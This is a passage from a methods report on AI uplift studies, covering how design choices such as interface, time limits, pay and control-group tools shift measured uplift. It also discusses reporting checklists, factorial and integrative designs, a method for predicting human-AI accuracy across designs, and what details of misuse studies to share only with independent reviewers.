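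Large effects are the most likely to keep their sign when the design changes. If a study with the same standard error of 3 had found an uplift of 30 points instead of 10, and τ was still 8, the uplift under another design would probably fall between 7 and 53 points. The size of the uplift would be very uncertain, but the AI would almost certainly help. The medical trials with GPT-4 and the fact-checking experiments found uplifts of 10 points or less.

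## What studies should test and report

Readers need to know a study's design to judge whether its result would hold under a different one, but researchers who run uplift studies say that published accounts often omit design details. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of these researchers about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. The researchers expected three of the studies to stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons.

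The interviewees described nine problems. Before a study starts, researchers have to find realistic tasks, decide what the control group may use, recruit suitable people and allow for differences in how well they use AI. While it runs, the model may change, people in the control group may use AI anyway, and participants' expectations may affect their work. Afterwards, researchers have to document what they did and work out how far the result applies to other models and later years.

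One interviewee said it was often very hard to tell from model cards, developers' public reports on their models, what an uplift study had involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The interviewee also couldn't tell whether participants had taken a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. In the spreadsheet example, moving six minutes from one stage to another turned a gain into a loss, so a reader who doesn't know whether participants had a day or a week can learn little from the result.

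Paskov and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's youth, trade secrets and security concerns. One interviewee noted that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a developer for access to its model may not be able to insist on such a contract. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers decide what to leave out.

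### What existing standards ask for

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine, and SPIRIT is a similar checklist for trial plans. Both now have extensions for AI, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarizes. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on matters such as the algorithm's version, the policy on updates and how people interacted with the AI. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers should specify the interface, the AI's intended use, its input data and their plans for handling updates. The summary includes no requirement about the length of stages. Both extensions also assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, but a commercial chatbot may change during it.

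The paper's 33 guidelines are closer to what uplift studies need. Under them, researchers should share their instructions, scoring rubrics and AI prompts, and log when participants start and finish each task, how long they are idle and how often they query the AI. Researchers should also report all pilot findings, the resulting changes, and every exclusion with its reason. The guidelines don't specifically cover sharing screenshots or a working copy of the interface. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

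*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous capabilities, but warns that meeting them is not enough for an uplift study. Under these criteria, a report that compares a model's score with people's should state who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform well, and how their test differed from the model's. *STREAM* also cites separate standards for these human baselines by Wei and colleagues. It credits them with the criticism that some reports call a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. A human baseline resembles a control condition, but nobody in it works with the AI, so a checklist for baselines can't cover what the AI group in an uplift study sees or is told to do.

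*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations in general, asks evaluators to run a pilot, calibrate baselines and provide their rubrics.

The biggest gap in the 33 guidelines is that none recommends varying the interface, wording or stage lengths, so a team could follow all of them and still measure uplift under only one design. The paper does advise readers to treat a single study as evidence about a specific configuration.

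It also argues against adopting only some of the guidelines, because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. This is a fair point about running a study, but it applies less to reporting, because a screenshot helps readers even if the team never registered its plans.

### Ten things to report

The cases in the earlier sections suggest a shorter list.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
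|---|---|
| Screenshots or a working copy of the interface | The same AI output can help people in one layout and not in another |
| Full instructions for both groups | Participants can't aim for the best answer if they have to guess the goal or the odds |
| Minutes for each stage, and whether a clock was visible | The same total time can produce a gain or a loss, depending on how the team divides it |
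| Model version and settings, including filters and delays | A model's name may cover several versions that behave differently |
| Tools the control group could use, and did use | A badly equipped control group makes any AI look better |
| Scoring rule and pass mark | A different pass mark can change which group comes out ahead |
| Pay, including bonuses and penalties | Pay affects effort and who agrees to work without AI |
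| Pilots, and changes made after them | The team may have chosen the design with the largest effect |
| Exclusions, dropouts and missing tasks in each group | The people or tasks that are missing may be the ones AI helps most |
| Results by stage | A final score can't show whether people got bad advice or ignored good advice |

Most of this takes little work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that sample answers for its own, more technical criteria often needed only a few sentences.

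A working copy of the interface is better than screenshots because it also shows delays, default settings and how the program handles answers. The answer box that distorted Shi and colleagues' results would probably have looked normal in a screenshot.

Studies should report more than averages for each stage. If people answer before they see the AI's advice, studies can report how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Chen and colleagues' counts made this breakdown possible for the meal study. For longer tasks, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends also recording the number and type of mistakes, such as using the wrong reagent, in each segment.

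The 33 guidelines come with a template for stating a result, which has slots for the population and task, the AI access, the effect, the comparison and the study period. Adding slots for the interface and the time limit would make it more useful. Ruth's team could then write that, among paid online participants who had three minutes for each claim, seeing a chatbot's verdict and reasons after giving their own answer raised accuracy by 8 points compared with web search alone.

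### Testing several designs at once

Even when a team reports its design well, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that design unless the team also varies it. Researchers can do this with a factorial experiment, in which they test every combination of settings for two or more design features.

Suppose Ruth's team varies three things: whether people have the chatbot, whether they get three minutes or 45 seconds per claim, and whether they earn a flat fee or a bonus for correct answers. This 2 × 2 × 2 design has eight groups. The first three rows of the table use the invented results from the start of the report, and the last row is new.

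| Time per claim | Pay | With the chatbot | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Flat fee | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| 3 minutes | Bonus | 81% | 73% | 8 points |
| 45 seconds | Flat fee | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 45 seconds | Bonus | 78% | 58% | 20 points |

Average uplift is 13 points. It is 10 points higher with the short time limit than with the long one (18 vs. 8), and 2 points higher with the bonus than with the flat fee (14 vs. 12). A team that changed one feature at a time from the starting design would have found that the bonus makes no difference and missed that it adds 4 points under the other time limit.

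Suppose the team recruits 800 people, 100 for each group, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The last column shows the smallest true effect the team would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| What the team estimates | Standard error | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average uplift over the four versions | 1.1 points | ± 2.1 | 3 points |
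| Uplift in one version | 2.1 points | ± 4.2 | 6 points |
| Change in uplift from the shorter time limit | 2.1 points | ± 4.2 | 6 points |
| How much the bonus alters that change | 4.2 points | ± 8.3 | 12 points |

The team would almost certainly detect the 10-point effect of the time limit but would probably miss the 2-point effect of the bonus and the 4-point effect of the combination.

If all 800 people had worked under the starting design, the standard error of its uplift would have been 1.1 points. The factorial study estimates the average uplift just as precisely, but its interval for any single version is twice as wide. It seems worth that loss of precision unless the team knows exactly which version people will use.

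This team would need 3,200 people to measure a change in uplift as precisely as average uplift. The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims, which would raise that number by about 70%. A prediction interval requires a good estimate of how much uplift varies between designs, and four versions are too few to provide one.

Features that only the AI group sees, such as the chatbot's reasons, a verdict, or an instruction telling doctors to paste in the whole case, need fewer participants to test. For example, the team can measure how reasons affect uplift by comparing people who use the chatbot with reasons to people who use it without them. With 400 chatbot users split evenly, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points instead of 2.1, so the team needs half as many people for the same precision.

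### Many features, or a whole space of designs

With more than a few features, a team can let the computer choose each participant's settings at random, one feature at a time. It can then fit the equation

score = α + β·AI + Σ γⱼDⱼ + Σ δⱼ(AI × Dⱼ) + ε

AI is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for the rest, and Dⱼ is ½ or −½ depending on which setting of feature j a person got. β is the average uplift, γⱼ is the effect of the feature on people without the chatbot, and δⱼ is how much the feature changes uplift. If half the participants get each setting, the standard error of δⱼ is about 4σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of scores and N is the number of participants. That is again 2.1 points for 800 participants, however many features the team varies.

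If a study tests ten features that have no effect on uplift, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The team should therefore name in advance the few features it cares about most and treat the rest as exploratory.

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed an approach called integrative experiment design. Researchers list all the ways experiments on a question could differ and run a sample of the possible combinations. They then use the results to build theories that predict the outcomes of designs they haven't run, and test those predictions.

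For uplift studies, the list of features could include the order of stages, the time limit, the participants' expertise and how often the AI is right. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 designs, so a team could run only a small share of them. The approach works only if the list includes the features that matter, and Huber and colleagues mostly did not include those when they classified their designs.

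### Predicting designs from one experiment

Researchers can sometimes predict how people will do under a new design from how they responded to the AI in an earlier experiment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a method for doing this. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o supplied the probability that each one was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

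In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, and saw the AI's exact probability every time. The researchers used the results to plot V(x), the share of judgments people get right when the AI gives a statement probability x of being true. For example, V(0.5) is 62%, so people do better than chance when the AI's probability favors neither answer.

Now suppose a new design gives people vaguer messages. Each message still implies some probability, so the prediction is

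accuracy = Σ (share of statements that get the message) × V(probability that the message implies)

If people get no help from the AI, they know only that 65.4% of the statements are true, so their predicted accuracy is V(0.654), or 67.3%. If the AI judges some statements by itself, the researchers use its accuracy for those.

They then tested five designs on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each design.

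| Design | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction is within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy, and the method correctly picked the best designs. The agreement is weaker evidence for the last two designs, where the AI probably decided more than half of the statements. The researchers used the AI's expected accuracy for those statements in both columns, so only the statements people decided tested the predictions.

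The method did much worse at predicting uplift. It predicted that showing the AI's exact probability would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but the measured gain was 3.5. People did slightly worse than predicted with the AI and slightly better without it, and both errors made the predicted uplift too high.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the unaided result. The prediction came from statements that the AI rated about 65% likely to be true, which tend to be difficult. The people without help judged all kinds of statements, including ones that were easy for the AI and somewhat easier for people too.

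The method also assumes that people respond only to the probability a message implies, not to its wording. The researchers wrote every message as a probability to avoid wording effects, so the experiment can't show whether "likely false" or a red light would work as well as "24%". It also can't predict the effect of quotations, reasons or a longer time limit. Within these limits, the method looks useful for choosing which designs to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

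### The list filled in

Agarwal and colleagues' study is better documented than most in this report. The right-hand column of the table lists what the paper's experiment section leaves out.

| Item | What the paper reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Screenshots of the three main screens | A working copy |
| Instructions | Full text in an appendix | Nothing |
| Time | A median of 44 minutes for the first experiment, and an average of 47 seconds per statement | Whether there was a time limit |
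| Model | GPT-4o without internet access, with the exact prompt | Which version of GPT-4o |
| Control tools | A Google link and any outside source; people without AI help reported using sources for 69% of statements | Whether those sources could include other AI tools |
| Scoring | Correct if the person's probability is on the right side of 50% | Nothing |
| Pay | 35 cents per correct answer and a chance to win $20 | Any flat fee |
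| Pilots and changes | Five designs instead of the planned four, and eight statements for each instead of ten | Whether the team ran a pilot before the first experiment |
| Exclusions | Practice statements; 98% and 96% of people finished the two experiments | Whether people who failed the comprehension questions could continue |
| Results by stage | Results for both experiments, and checks on the order of designs | Nothing; people saw the AI's message from the start, so each judgment had one stage |

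The most important omission is a sentence on which tools people could use in the condition without help. If some of them pasted statements into a chatbot, or read an AI-written summary at the top of Google's results, the 3.5-point uplift is the gain from a second AI, not from having AI at all.

The paper does not report the model version, but this matters less than it would in a study of a live chatbot, because the AI only supplied a probability for each statement and the paper gives the exact prompt and calibration method.

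The researchers also checked the official labels of 50 statements and reported that they disagreed with three and had too little information to judge another three. If up to 12% of the labels are doubtful, some of the "mistakes" that people and the AI made were probably not mistakes, and the measured uplift could be too small.

### The cost of testing more designs

The obvious objection is that uplift studies are already slow and expensive. Running eight versions of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, each with enough people for a clear result, would be infeasible, especially because so few participants finished the core tasks.

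A team can vary only some features of a study. For example, it could randomly assign half of the AI group to a lesson in using photos to troubleshoot experiments, then compare how many steps each half completes. It could also test features on a cheaper proxy task first, though the results may not carry over to the main task.

Simulated participants could reduce the cost of pilots. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested adding AI agents to pilot studies to find badly designed tasks and loopholes. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds a study from its paper and supplementary materials and runs it with simulated participants. People who tried it on studies they knew well compared the rebuilt version with the original and corrected inaccurate or missing information. Rebuilding a study this way may be a good test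 of whether its description is complete enough for someone else to repeat it. Simulated participants would be poorly suited to measuring uplift, because an uplift study needs to find out whether real people follow an AI's advice.

### Models that change during a study

A model can also change during a study. One interviewee's team noticed that what appeared to be the same model had started refusing more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

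Random assignment keeps a model update from biasing the comparison between designs if the team tests them all at the same time. The update then affects every group, although the results reflect a changing model. If the team tests one interface in spring and another in autumn, it can't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of an update made in between.

The best solution is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of the model until the study ends, as Paskov and colleagues propose. If a developer refuses, the team can record the model's identifier with every reply and send the model the same test questions each day to at least detect changes. When the AI's output doesn't depend on what participants type, the team can generate all of it in advance.

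A new model may come out before a team publishes its study. A full description of the methods is then more valuable, because another team can repeat the study with the new model only if it knows what to keep the same.

### What to publish and what to show a reviewer

Some details of misuse studies could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party. It also shows how to publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

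Much of the ten-item list is safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that participants had two days, earned $30 an hour and could use Google. Developers can usually publish the time limits, pay, control tools, exclusions and a screenshot with the task text removed. They could send the reviewer the tasks, the detailed rubric, the chat logs and any instructions for getting past a model's safeguards.

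The reviewer's statement should cover whether a passing score means that the plan would work, whether the team changed the rubric after seeing the results, and whether the control group had access to the best tools an attacker could find without the new model. Readers can't check these things for themselves, and a general assurance that the study was sound would be much less useful.

Such arrangements already exist in part. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer may be reluctant to criticize it. Publishing the reviewer's name, what they saw and who paid them would help readers decide how much to trust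 the review.
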